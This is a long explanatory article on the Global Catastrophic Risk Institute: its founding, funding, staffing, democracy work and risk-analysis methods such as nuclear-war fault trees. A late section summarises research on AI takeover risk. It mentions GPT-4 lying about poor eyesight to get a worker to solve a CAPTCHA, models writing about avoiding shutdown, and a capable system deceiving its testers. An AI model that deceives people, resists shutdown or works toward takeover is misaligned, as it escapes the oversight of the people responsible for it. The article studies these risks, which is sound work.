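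Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had existed for six years by then. When asked on an effective altruism forum in 2015 why he had started a new institute, Baum replied that he and Barrett had seen no existing one that could work across all the risks with rigorous methods of risk analysis and risk management. He called the Oxford institute "more philosophical" than his own. He said that, roughly, Oxford would develop the theory and his institute would apply it, but that this was a simplification and the two coordinated only informally.

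Because of this background, Baum prefers to rank actions instead of risks. In 2015 he named nuclear war and pandemics as probably the biggest risks for the next twelve months, but said he shied away from ranking risks, partly because they affect one another and partly because the best opportunity may lie with a smaller one. Suppose one danger has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century and another has a 0.1 per cent chance. If a grant could remove either a thousandth of the first chance or a tenth of the second, spending it on the second would prevent ten times as much risk. Baum thought that too many people in the field studied the risks themselves and too few studied how best to reduce them.

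The other result is an emphasis on what Baum calls stakeholder engagement. An analyst gets to know the decision-makers, learns what they are willing to do, and looks for risk-reducing measures they would accept. Their answers then affect the next round of analysis. Baum named the institute's meetings about nuclear weapons at the United Nations and at Washington think tanks as its most impressive achievement, ahead of any of its research.

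Both founders stayed active in the society where they had met. Barrett chaired a session on global catastrophic risks that GCRI hosted at the society's 2019 meeting, and Baum has chaired the society's specialist group on risk, policy and law.

### What the institute means by the term

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has described its subject as events that could "significantly harm or even destroy" civilization worldwide. The wording sets no minimum number of deaths. In 2015 Baum gave totalitarianism as an example of a global catastrophic risk that might not kill many people, and suggested toxic chemicals as another, though he wasn't sure they were a large enough danger.

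Baum also wrote then that the institute's use of the term often confused effective altruists. Readers of Bostrom would probably expect an organisation with this name to work on all disasters above some minimum global scale, including many from which humanity would recover. The institute instead concentrated on major permanent harm, so it used the term to mean something closer to existential risk.

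The two descriptions differ, because a pandemic that killed a billion people and left no lasting damage would "significantly harm" civilization without harming it permanently. The first description suits an institute that wants to talk to officials, few of whom think about humanity's permanent prospects. The second better reflects Baum's own priorities in 2015, when he said that unless people avoid catastrophe "nothing else really matters", because it would undo all other good work. He could think of only one plausible objection, that some other activity might offer permanent gains as large as the losses from catastrophe, which is roughly the case that MacAskill has since made. Baum therefore accepted most of the argument from the far future, although his paper published that year argued that people seldom need to use it.

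### Legal structure and income

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is a project of a larger charity, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, which acts as its fiscal sponsor. The institute describes a fiscal sponsor as an umbrella organisation for nonprofit projects that are too small to justify a separate legal existence, or that want somebody else to handle administration. Its earlier sponsor was Blue Marble Space, a nonprofit that promotes international unity through space exploration and had Baum on its board of advisers. Donors now make their cheques out to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs and write the institute's name on the memo line. In 2015 the institute saved money by having no office.

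A sponsored project does not normally file a tax return of its own, so outsiders can't look up its yearly income as they could for an independent charity. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) includes a list of grants, which he describes as a selection of major items. The grants to the institute on that list add up as follows:

| Source | Years | Total | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation | 2017–2022 | $975,000 | Artificial intelligence |
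| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2020–2024 | $450,000 | None given |
| US Department of Homeland Security | 2013–2016 | $185,000 | Dangerous new technologies; failures of authentication in computer systems |
| Future of Life Institute, with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy | 2015 | $100,000 | Safe development of artificial superintelligence |
| Global Challenges Foundation | 2014–2015 | $58,000 | Nuclear war; reports on global risks |
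| Three smaller sources | 2011–2018 | $42,000 | Various |

The grants on Baum's list total about $1.8 million over fourteen years, or roughly $130,000 a year. Open Philanthropy once listed the institute among a handful of small groups that worked on global catastrophic risks in general. It estimated that the largest of them, including the Future of Humanity Institute, each had about $1.1 million a year.

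Nearly three-fifths of the listed money had a stated purpose connected to artificial intelligence, although Baum and Barrett had founded the institute to study all the risks together. In 2015 Baum was trying to raise up to about $1 million a year for integrated assessment, a single study of all the global catastrophic risks and the best ways to reduce them. He said most institutional funders had programmes for only one risk at a time, so the institute was piecing the study together from its other projects.

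The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, the institute had received nearly $450,000 from the fund by June 2022. Baum lists only $397,000 from the fund up to that date, plus $53,000 in 2024. If he left out some smaller grants and the wiki entry is right, the fund had given about $500,000 by the end of 2024, which is still only a little over half of what the Irlam foundation gave.

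The institute produced a good deal in 2018 with few resources. *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates*, a forum post, puts its budget for that year at around $140,000 and its staff at the equivalent of about one and a half full-time workers. The institute published six research papers that year and led an effort to inform the US Congress about artificial intelligence and national security.

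Relying on a few wealthy donors is risky, as became obvious when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Money from FTX had funded work on global catastrophic risk, and in December 2022 the institute published a statement on the ethics of funding sources. Baum's list includes no grant from FTX.

### Advising and fellowships

*AMA Seth Baum Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, a later question-and-answer session on the same forum, divides the institute's work into research, outreach and support for the community of people working on global catastrophic risk. This support is mostly advice. Since 2019 the institute has run an annual Advising and Collaboration Program, with an open call to people who want to enter the field or move within it. Respondents can discuss their plans with the institute, which introduces some of them to others in its professional network.

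In the programme's sixth year, GCRI spoke to 23 people from around the world and made 16 introductions, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2024). Baum writes in the *Bio* on his website that the programme has supported over 300 students and professionals in seven years. That averages more than 40 a year, so either 2024 was a quiet year or the larger total includes some people who received less intensive help.

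A fellowship programme, in its third year in 2024, involves closer work with fewer people. Of the three fellows that year, one worked on international peace and East Asia, one on the field of global catastrophic risk in Africa, and one on building connections with undergraduate teaching and the insurance industry. In 2015, Baum said he had tried to interest some insurers in covering global catastrophes and was "pretty sure it just can't be done". He thought governments were more promising, since they don't need to make a profit from protection.

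Giving advice costs little, and it suits an institute that knows many specialists but can't afford to hire them. The value of the advice is hard to measure. The number of conversations and introductions shows how active the institute was, but not how many of the people it advised found work in the field, or how many would have done so anyway.

### From five people to one

The institute has been small for most of its history. In 2015 Baum was its only full-time employee. A few others did paid part-time work, and many more contributed as volunteers or as part of their jobs elsewhere. Barrett was working as a senior risk analyst at another organisation, as Futurism reported in *These Researchers Want to Prepare Us for the Post-Apocalypse*.

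The core team was largest in 2021 and 2022, when it had five people. By late 2024 only Baum and Barrett were left. Baum lists grants of $457,000 in 2021 and $200,000 in 2022, but only $53,000 for the next two years together. A shortage of money is therefore a plausible reason the team shrank, though the list is incomplete and can't establish this.

Barrett then joined the US government as a senior technical adviser at the National Risk Management Center, part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency belongs to the same department that had given the institute some of its first substantial grants. He could not take the job and remain director of research, a position he had held since 2011, so he became one of the institute's three senior advisers, alongside Gary Ackerman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. This left Baum as the only member of the core team.

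In the 2024 report he is unusually frank about this for the head of a charity that depends on donations. He says even five people was a small team for an organisation that had been active for a decade, and writes, "I take full responsibility for this." He says the institute worked among people who were more interested in single risks than in its work across all of them, but that he and his colleagues could still have done a lot differently.

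The grants support the first part of his explanation. The institute twice received $250,000 for work on artificial intelligence, and the list shows no grant of that size for work across the risks. The second part is harder to judge because Baum doesn't say in the report what the mistakes were. In 2015 he had said that the institute's biggest mistake so far was taking on an "ad hoc, unfocused mix of projects", and he expected integrated assessment to help it choose between projects. Its five publications in 2024 still varied widely, and included a survey of 168 scientists about the origin of COVID-19, papers on climate change and artificial intelligence, and a philosophical analysis of whether diversity is good in itself. An institute that covers every global catastrophic risk can't avoid some variety, but it is difficult for one or two people to become known for so many subjects.

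Baum considered closing the institute but decided against it because he still saw a need for an independent organisation that could compare the risks, find the connections between them, and develop solutions for all of them together. He argued that specialists who each work on one risk can unknowingly do harm by reducing it in a way that increases another. He also saw some advantage in being able to change direction quickly. He had spent much of the year reorganising the institute, which included "a lot of things that I should have done a long time ago", and he warned that success was not guaranteed.

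### The turn towards democracy and public participation

In January 2023 the institute announced a shift towards "public scholarship", meaning contributions to public and policy debates. The first results were two articles on climate policy around New York, where Baum lives, one about the city's housing plans and the other about the expansion of a toll road. Baum had told the forum in 2015 that local politics was "seriously underrated", because people can change policies there and make connections that help them at higher levels.

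On 1 May 2025 the institute launched a new website, gcri.org, with articles by Baum on democracy, artificial intelligence, world peace and the war in Ukraine. In October he started two video channels, one for his own views and one for the institute's introductions to the subject.

The article on democracy began a series on democracy and global catastrophic risk that had seven parts by July 2026. Baum (2026) writes on his homepage that the 2024 US election and the Trump administration that followed made him deeply concerned about the threats of extreme catastrophe and the loss of democracy in his country. He turned to political science for explanations and concluded that the administration was a major problem but that many of the causes were older. He writes that from about the 1970s, American political culture became more individualistic and more accepting of inequality and corruption, while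 fewer people took part in civic life or supported government solutions to social problems.

Each article covers part of this account. One from January 2026 discusses research that found many Americans already consider the status quo catastrophic, which matters for anyone asking them to help protect civilization as it is. In February, Baum proposed "democratic welfarism" as the successor to the New Deal and neoliberalism, which he thinks have successively dominated American politics. Articles in May, June and July covered political corruption, how campaigns with and without much public participation have fared, and how citizens build political power.

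The institute also did more work on war. In March 2026 it published a symposium on world peace, a collection of articles by invited experts on whether peace is worth pursuing and how governments and citizens might advance it. Baum is interested in peace because better relations between rival countries could make several catastrophic risks, not only nuclear war, easier to handle at once. In August the institute published *The Complex Relationship Between Militaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Baum and four colleagues with backgrounds in military affairs and international security. The report covers the use of force and less obvious effects of armed forces, such as the environmental damage they cause, their research on new technology, their activities in space and their role in disaster response.

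Baum's view of his own profession has changed the most. He now thinks that risk experts, himself included, have contributed to the decline of democracy. They usually give politically neutral technical advice directly to officials. He still thinks this advice is valuable, but he objects that it leaves out ordinary citizens, so there is no organised public to push back when officials make bad decisions. He therefore thinks experts should also help citizens organise and campaign for better policies. He expects this to spread political power more widely and help citizens elect better politicians and put pressure on them in office.

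In 2015 he had mainly advised people who wanted to influence policy to get involved in decision-making and build relationships with those in charge. He even saw an advantage in the public's retreat from politics, since it left less competition for anyone who did engage. That strategy depends on officials who will listen to good advice, and an expert who knows only officials has nobody else to turn to if they stop listening.

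Baum supports his argument with examples. In the 1980s, Americans across the country campaigned for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union. He believes this helped end the Cold War and may have prevented a large nuclear war. In the 2010s, climate campaigners failed with a narrow insider strategy, then succeeded after they involved the grassroots. More recently, public opposition to data centres has begun to change policy and damage the business of AI companies.

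These cases suggest that public campaigns can matter, but they don't show how much. Reform within the Soviet Union also helped to end the Cold War, and nobody can know whether a nuclear war would otherwise have happened. Solar and wind power became far cheaper between the climate campaigners' failure and their success, which would have made climate laws easier to pass under either strategy.

Baum considers public opposition to nuclear power harmful and blames it on mistaken beliefs about the risks of different energy sources. A large, well-organised movement can therefore make a global risk worse. He proposes that experts help inform what citizens campaign for. This is sensible, but it requires citizens to trust the experts, and people who have decided that a technology is dangerous may not listen to an analyst who says it is safer than the alternatives.

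The institute can do only part of what Baum recommends. US tax law forbids charities like its sponsor to campaign for or against candidates for office and limits how much they can lobby. The institute can still publish research on which campaigns have worked and explain the risks to groups that already have members, while other organisations do the campaigning.

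## How the institute analyses risks

The institute's advice, both to officials and to citizens deciding what to campaign for, depends on how likely each catastrophe is and what would make it less likely. Most of these catastrophes have never happened, so their likelihood can't be estimated by counting past cases. Baum, Barrett and their colleagues instead break the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimate each step separately.

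### Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

Analysts usually estimate the probability of an event from how often it has happened. If road crashes kill 1.25 million people a year in a world of 7.6 billion, the average person has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of dying in one each year. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, explain why this method doesn't work for nuclear war. At the time there had been one nuclear war, the Second World War, in 72 years, which suggests a probability of 1 in 72 a year. But the United States invented the bomb during that war and had no enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so nothing quite like it can happen again. The probability also rises and falls with international tension, and several later crises might have led to nuclear war. The historical record also could not include a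 war that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

Analysts can learn more from events that stopped short of war. In 2008 the American engineer Martin Hellman described how a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 could end in nuclear war. He needed four things to happen: an initiating event, a full crisis, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. He counted three initiating events in 50 years, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three had become a crisis. The last two steps had never happened, so he assumed that each had a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. The lowest and highest results are:

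0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 a year, or 1 in 5,000

0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 a year, or 1 in 200

This 25-fold gap comes entirely from the two steps with no historical record. Baum and colleagues think Hellman should have used ranges for the other two steps as well, because one more or one fewer event would have changed his figures considerably.

Statisticians have a formula for estimating how likely a step is to fail when it has never failed before. They start by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then adjust for the record. After n occasions without a failure, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2), which is 1/2 before any occasions, 1/3 after one and 1/100 after 98. The formula sensibly never gives zero, but when n is small the result mostly reflects the starting assumption.

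### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an accident into the combinations of events that would cause it. Engineers use fault trees to assess nuclear power plants. They put the accident at the top and its causes below, joined by AND where all the causes are necessary and by OR where any one is enough. Here is a small tree for a hospital that loses all its electricity, with invented numbers:

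- The hospital loses all power (AND)
  - The mains supply fails: twice a year
  - The backup generator fails (OR)
    - It does not start: 3 per cent of the time
    - It has no fuel: 2 per cent of the time

The generator works only if it starts and has fuel, and the probability of both is 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.951. The chance that it fails is therefore 1 − 0.951 = 0.049. Adding 3 and 2 per cent would give 0.05, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the occasions when both go wrong. Since the mains fails twice a year, the hospital loses all power 2 × 0.049 = 0.098 times a year, or about once a decade.

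If blackouts happen at random at an average rate of one a decade, some decades will have none and others more than one. At a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one blackout in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). For the hospital over ten years, that is about 62 per cent.

The tree also shows which repairs are worth making. Checking the fuel so carefully that the tank is never empty would reduce the rate to 0.06 a year. A second, separate generator would reduce it to 2 × 0.049 × 0.049, or about once in 200 years. But this multiplication is correct only if the generators fail independently. If the storm that brings down the power lines also floods the basement where both generators stand, they will fail together, and the true risk will be much higher.

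### Nuclear war by false alarm

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used a fault tree to estimate how likely the United States or Russia is to launch nuclear missiles because it wrongly believes that the other has already done so. They call this inadvertent war. Their model excludes deliberate first strikes and launches that leaders never ordered, which they call accidental.

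Incoming missiles could arrive within half an hour and destroy a country's ability to order a coordinated reply, so both countries can launch before the missiles land. An American alarm would lead to war through these steps:

1. A satellite or radar detects signs of an attack, and officers hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate.
2. If a second kind of sensor confirms the signs, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference.
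3. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they hold a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president.
4. The president decides to launch.

Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's procedure is roughly equivalent to the American one. Their data cover American alarms from 1977 to 1983, when between 43 and 255 a year reached the first conference. Two alarms a year reached the second conference in three of those seven years, and none did in the other four. No American alarm is publicly known to have reached the third. One Russian alarm reached the equivalent stage in January 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like a missile launched from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin activated the case used to authorise a nuclear launch, but did not order one.

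They used the formula for events that have never happened to estimate the probability that leaders would decide to launch. For calm times, the formula gives an average probability of 1 in 3 that leaders would launch on such an alarm, based on one alarm in 1995 that did not lead to a launch. They found no comparable case during a crisis, so the average for a crisis is 1 in 2. These probabilities are very high for a decision to start a nuclear war, and they come almost entirely from the formula's starting assumption.

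A simplified calculation with average values shows how the steps combine. Each country has about 0.86 alarms a year that reach the second conference, which makes about 63 in both countries over the 37 years that the model covers. If none of them had gone further, the chance that the next one would is about 1 in 65. The rate of war in calm times is then:

2 × 0.86 × 1/65 × 1/3 = 0.009 a year

This is close to the 0.01 they attribute to calm periods. They estimated the step from the second conference to the third as if no alarm had ever passed it, although they count the 1995 alarm as having reached the third conference. Including that alarm at both points would raise the estimate.

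A crisis makes an alarm more dangerous because officers would accept weaker evidence of an attack. In the model, an alarm from a single sensor is then enough evidence if nobody can explain it before time runs out. If officers need 3.5 minutes on average to explain an alarm, the chance that they still haven't explained it after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). Russian leaders might have 16 minutes if a missile seems to come from American soil, which leaves a 1 per cent chance that the alarm is still unexplained. If it seems to come from a submarine near their coast, they have almost no time, and the chance is close to 100 per cent.

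The authors assumed that a crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis most probably happens about once in 50 years and lasts 13 to 30 days. On average, that puts the two countries in a crisis for about half a day per year, yet crises account for about half of the estimated risk. A day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

To reflect their uncertainty, they drew a value for each input at random from its plausible range, calculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times. They also ran the model on the assumption that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times. These are the estimated probabilities of inadvertent war per year:

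| Estimate | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90 per cent range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The main estimate is 1 in 50 a year, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 14. The mean is about twice the median because a few very high results raise it.

If the probability of war were 0.07 a year, there would be only a 7 per cent chance of getting through 37 years without one. At 0.02 the chance would be 47 per cent, and at 0.0002 it would be 99 per cent. The peace since 1975 is therefore evidence against the highest estimates in this range, but it can't show whether the true probability is nearer 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000 a year.

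The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate would fall from 0.009 to 0.003. It would fall to 0.005 if only one country did so, or if both lowered their alert level half the time. These relative reductions depend less on the guess about what a president would do, because the same guess applies with and without each precaution.

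Each precaution could still increase the risk of intentional war. A country might exploit its rival's trust to launch a surprise attack from submarines close to the coast, or learn to detect when the rival had lowered its alert level. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute therefore cautioned that somebody should study this risk before recommending either precaution.

Barrett and colleagues also considered the possibility that one country would mistake a nuclear terrorist attack for an attack by the other. They estimated that ordinary false alarms reach leaders more than ten times as often. However, they assumed that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis, though a group that wanted to start a war might well do so.

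A serious weakness is that the alarm data was already about thirty years old in 2013. The American military had stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s. The formula also understates the benefit of better equipment. If better equipment has led to fewer alarms, the estimate rests on fewer that ended safely, so the model gives each remaining alarm a higher chance of reaching the president.

Barrett later wrote a shorter report for the research organisation RAND, with simple fault trees for three ways a misunderstanding could lead to a nuclear strike. He noted that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk.

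### Fourteen ways for a nuclear war to start

The 2018 model covers every nuclear-armed state and, as far as its authors could manage, every way in which a nuclear war could begin. It has two main branches. In one, a state knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons and deliberately strikes first. In the other, it strikes first but believes it is retaliating. The total rate of nuclear war is:

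(rate of threats × chance of a deliberate strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance of a mistaken reply)

Baum and colleagues divide these branches into 14 scenarios:

| Type of war | What could set it off | Scenarios | Example of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate first strike | A direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis, each of which could escalate on purpose or by mistake | 6 | Soviet and Chinese nuclear threats during their border conflict in 1969 |
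| Reply to a nuclear explosion that was not an act of war | An unauthorised explosion, a weapon built by terrorists, or an accident at home or abroad | 4 | Two bombs that fell from a damaged American bomber in North Carolina in 1961 |
| Reply to a false alarm | A military exercise, a non-military event, human error or a technical fault | 4 | A training tape loaded by mistake in 1979, which looked like a major Soviet attack |

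They also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War. During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a military site in Minnesota. The alarm for launching bombers sounded by mistake at an airfield in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway before anyone corrected the error. In 1983, a Soviet satellite registered sunlight on clouds as an American missile. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors.

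The paper does not estimate the probability of nuclear war, either in total or for any scenario, because that would require knowing how close each incident came to war, and specialists disagree about that. In one account of the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped to calm the captain, but that they had never been close to launching it deliberately. In 2014 Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued that many incidents had come quite close to nuclear war, but in 2017 Bruno Tertrais argued that none since 1945 had.

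The list of incidents is also uneven. More is known about the United States than about more secretive countries, and the list has no incidents for two scenarios: a proxy war that escalates by mistake and an accidental explosion on foreign soil. A count of incidents therefore can't show which scenario is most likely.

The number of scenarios can't show this either. Only three of the fourteen involve leaders who escalate on purpose, which is where deterrence should work best. The other eleven all involve some kind of mistake, and Baum and colleagues say that they raise questions about how reliable deterrence is. I agree, but one of the three might still carry more risk than the other eleven combined.

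Even without numbers, the model helps identify precautions that would work across many scenarios. Better relations between rival countries would make crises less common and false alarms less believable. A stronger norm against using nuclear weapons would make leaders more reluctant to use them in almost any situation.

### Pathways to an AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum applied the same method to artificial intelligence in *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe for risk and decision analysis* (2017). A superintelligence is an AI system much more intelligent than people. The model, which Baum calls ASI-PATH, covers systems that become superintelligent by repeatedly improving themselves.

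The accident at the top of the tree is a catastrophe caused by such a system. Broadly, it requires both that a system becomes powerful enough to take control and that people fail to make its behaviour safe. Either could happen in several ways. For example, developers might give the system harmful goals by mistake, or fail to contain it. Barrett and Baum combined the fault tree with an influence diagram, which shows where people's decisions could change the outcome.

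They had no equivalent of the American alarm records, because no superintelligence has ever existed. They took the structure of the tree from published theories, so it can show where two experts disagree but not which of them is right. Independence is also a problem, as with the two generators in the flooded basement, because a system capable of taking over the world might also be unusually good at deceiving the people who test it. Multiplying the chance that a powerful system exists by the chance that an ordinary system passes its safety tests would then underestimate the risk.

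By 2024, some people feared AI systems that already existed. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) examined the models behind products such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply to users. He compared them with seven characteristics that a system might need to take over the world with catastrophic results. Six concern its ability to take over, and the seventh its goals. Baum expressed the risk as the probability that a system could take over, multiplied by the probability that catastrophe would follow if it could.

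| Characteristic | Evidence from models of the time | Baum's reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing its own intelligence | Models improved at mathematics by training on their own answers to existing questions, and at coding by training on problems they had written themselves | The gains were narrow, and human developers still drove progress |
| Strategizing | Some models produced text about avoiding shutdown | They may have been imitating their training text, and they failed simple planning tasks |
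| Manipulating people | GPT-4 got a worker to solve a test meant to keep out robots by claiming to have poor eyesight | Models often invented facts or missed the point |
| Hacking | Models could write code for attacking and defending computers | They were tools for human operators |
| Technology research | Models helped scientists, especially in chemistry | They did not develop powerful technologies by themselves |
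| Economic productivity | Models made workers more productive, especially the less skilled | They were too unreliable to run a whole economy |
| Dangerous goals | Unclear | Unclear |

Baum considered strategizing arguably the most important ability, and models did badly at it. In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words reversed, as "Alice likes Bob" does. GPT-4 produced "We need both to survive", which makes no sense reversed ("Survive to both need we").

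Baum concluded that the models of the time had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over. On his website he summarises the paper as finding that they fell short on all seven characteristics, but in the paper he found some ability in each of the first six, with large gaps, and left open whether the models had dangerous goals. A model that only recognises patterns in text might not know that there is a world to take over, while one that understood the world well enough to take it over might also see that seizing more computers would help with its task. He also warned that the seven characteristics "may be neither necessary nor sufficient".

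Baum was less confident about future models. He thought deep learning, the technique behind them, probably had fundamental limits, but experts disagreed and earlier models had surprised their makers. He recommended watching for signs that models were acquiring the seven characteristics and being ready to govern them more aggressively if they did. He thought extreme measures might be unwarranted until then.

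Those ratings are now out of date, because Baum relied mostly on studies from 2022 and 2023, and later models are far better at planning, writing software and finding security flaws. His view has changed less. In April 2025 he remained sceptical, partly because of the theory that language models are "bags of heuristics", meaning large collections of separate rules of thumb with no general understanding. In April 2026 he described the past year's progress as mixed and proposed a strategy suited to the difficult politics of the United States. That July he still called an imminent takeover unlikely on his homepage, though with "some worrying uncertainty". He also wrote that month about recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI. Hacking is one of his seven characteristics, so such incidents are among the signs he had said people should watch for.

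### Integrated assessment

A separate fault tree for each danger can miss how dangers affect one another. Baum wanted integrated assessment, the joint study of all the risks, to account for these effects. In *Risk-risk tradeoff analysis of nuclear explosives for asteroid deflection* (2019), he considered whether a programme to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives would reduce the risk of a collision by more than it increased the risk of violent conflict.

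A nuclear explosion near an asteroid would vaporise part of its surface, and the recoil would push the asteroid onto a different course. This might be the only method now available that is powerful enough to deflect a large asteroid discovered late. But governments would have to keep nuclear explosives for the purpose, which could give them a reason to resist disarmament or an excuse to develop new weapons. They would also have to set aside the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear explosions in space.

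A rough comparison suggests that even a small increase in the risk of war could outweigh the benefit. Asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, a chance of 2 in a million each year, and even a perfect programme could prevent no more than that. The 2013 model's median estimate for inadvertent nuclear war is 9,000 in a million each year. Assuming a collision and a war would do equal harm, the programme would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of war by more than one part in 4,500.

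Astronomers have already found most asteroids of that size, and none is due to hit the Earth in the next century, so the present benefit is smaller still. The calculation would change completely if they found one on a collision course. It would also change if keeping nuclear weapons prevents more wars than it causes, as many supporters of deterrence believe. The decision therefore depends much more on how governments would behave than on how many asteroids there are.

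Baum and two colleagues studied another such interaction in 2013. Governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a few years, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights, the suppressed warming would return quickly and the survivors would face a second catastrophe. Nuclear power also involves a tradeoff between risks, since it reduces greenhouse gas emissions but can help more countries build nuclear weapons.

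A complete integrated assessment would be an enormous task. With only eight risks, there are already 56 ways in which one could affect another, not counting interactions among three or more. Baum and Barrett's 2017 paper on the idea is titled *Towards an integrated assessment of global catastrophic risk*, and GCRI's *Publications* lists no completed assessment after it. The asteroid study suggests that it is more practical to start from a particular decision and follow only the interactions that could change it.

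### Whether humanity's survival makes natural risks negligible

Some natural hazards seem to have a very long record. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this to argue that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. At that rate, humanity would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving so long. Many researchers concluded that natural risks are tiny compared with those that people create.

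In *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks* (2023), Baum argued that the risk of a global catastrophe from natural causes may be larger than earlier studies estimated. The long record of human history shows that hunter-gatherers and early farmers survived natural hazards, but it contains very little information about whether modern civilization could withstand the same hazards.

In 1859, for example, a great solar storm disrupted telegraph lines. People in the Stone Age would have noticed only unusual lights in the sky during such a storm. Today it could damage the power grids that people rely on for water, food and medicine, so most of the record of human survival is irrelevant to this danger. If civilization has depended on electricity for about 100 years without collapsing, the same kind of statistical test that Barrett and colleagues applied to nuclear war rules out only an annual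 risk above about 3 per cent.

Modern societies are also better protected in some ways, with vaccines, telescopes that can find asteroids, and ships that can bring food to a region where the harvest has failed. Baum's argument is therefore a good reason not to dismiss natural risks, but it doesn't show that they are high. It is also stronger for the collapse of civilization than for extinction, because some people still live without electricity or global trade, much as the survivors of past natural catastrophes did.

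### How well anyone can estimate these probabilities

In 2020 SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods that researchers had used to estimate the likelihood of existential catastrophes. They compared the methods by how rigorous they were, how well they dealt with uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources could use them, and how useful they were for communication and policy. They concluded that no method was best for every purpose. They also complained that people in the field often repeated figures from poor applications of a method when better applications were available.

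Baum replied in the same journal, *Futures*, that the best methods are also the hardest to use. A researcher can ask a few experts for their guesses in an afternoon, while a detailed model of nuclear war can take months and may depend on data that governments keep secret. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. If moving submarines would cut the risk of nuclear war by two-thirds at little cost or danger, governments should move them whether the risk is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000 a year. They do need an estimate of the risk to decide whether to spend a large sum on preventing nuclear war or on preventing pandemics.

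Beard, Rowe and Fox replied that they broadly agreed with Baum, but they thought researchers could still make some easy improvements in how they chose and applied methods, and that the context of a probability claim matters. Both sides therefore thought such estimates were worth making, and disagreed mainly about how much effort it would take to improve them. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, likewise think estimating the probability of specific events can help people understand and manage nuclear escalation.

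The 2013 model supports Baum's point about effort but also shows its limits. Barrett and colleagues made their assumptions explicit, so anyone with better data on false alarms can replace the old figures. But they could not determine through modelling what a president would do with a few minutes to decide, and that uncertainty helps to explain why the top of their range is 350 times the bottom. Quoting their estimate of 2 per cent a year without the range greatly overstates what they knew.

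## Who does the research, and disputes over its methods and values

Beard, Rowe and Fox, who worked in the field, complained in 2020 that its researchers often repeat poor estimates. Other insiders have asked who does the research and whose values it reflects. They had no systematic count of the field's publications to draw on until Jehn, Engler and colleagues provided one in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025).

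### Counting the publications

On 3 July 2024 Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They searched titles, abstracts and any full text OpenAlex had, and found 3,437 documents.

They then grouped the documents by their references, since two works that cite the same sources are probably about similar things. A source that hundreds of documents cite is weak evidence that any two of them are alike, so they divided the weight of each shared source by the number of times the collection cites it. For example, a shared source with 5 citations adds 1/5 to the link between two papers, while one with 500 citations adds only 1/500.

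About half of the documents had little or nothing in common with the main group. A computer program sorted the others into clusters, and the authors read titles and abstracts to decide what each cluster was about. They dropped clusters that most of them judged irrelevant, for example because the documents used "existential risk" for a danger to a single patient. They kept 1,105 documents, just under a third of the original number, in ten main clusters:

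| Cluster | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, estimates of probability, duties to future people, settling space |
| Artificial intelligence | Loss of human control, races between developers, whether AI systems deserve moral consideration |
| Climate change | How warming could lead to catastrophe, and whether cooling the planet artificially would be worse |
| Governance | International institutions, and especially the regulation of artificial cooling |
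| Pandemics | Mostly the management of COVID-19 and earlier epidemics |
| Transhumanism | Whether changing people biologically, for example to make them more moral, would lower or raise the risk |
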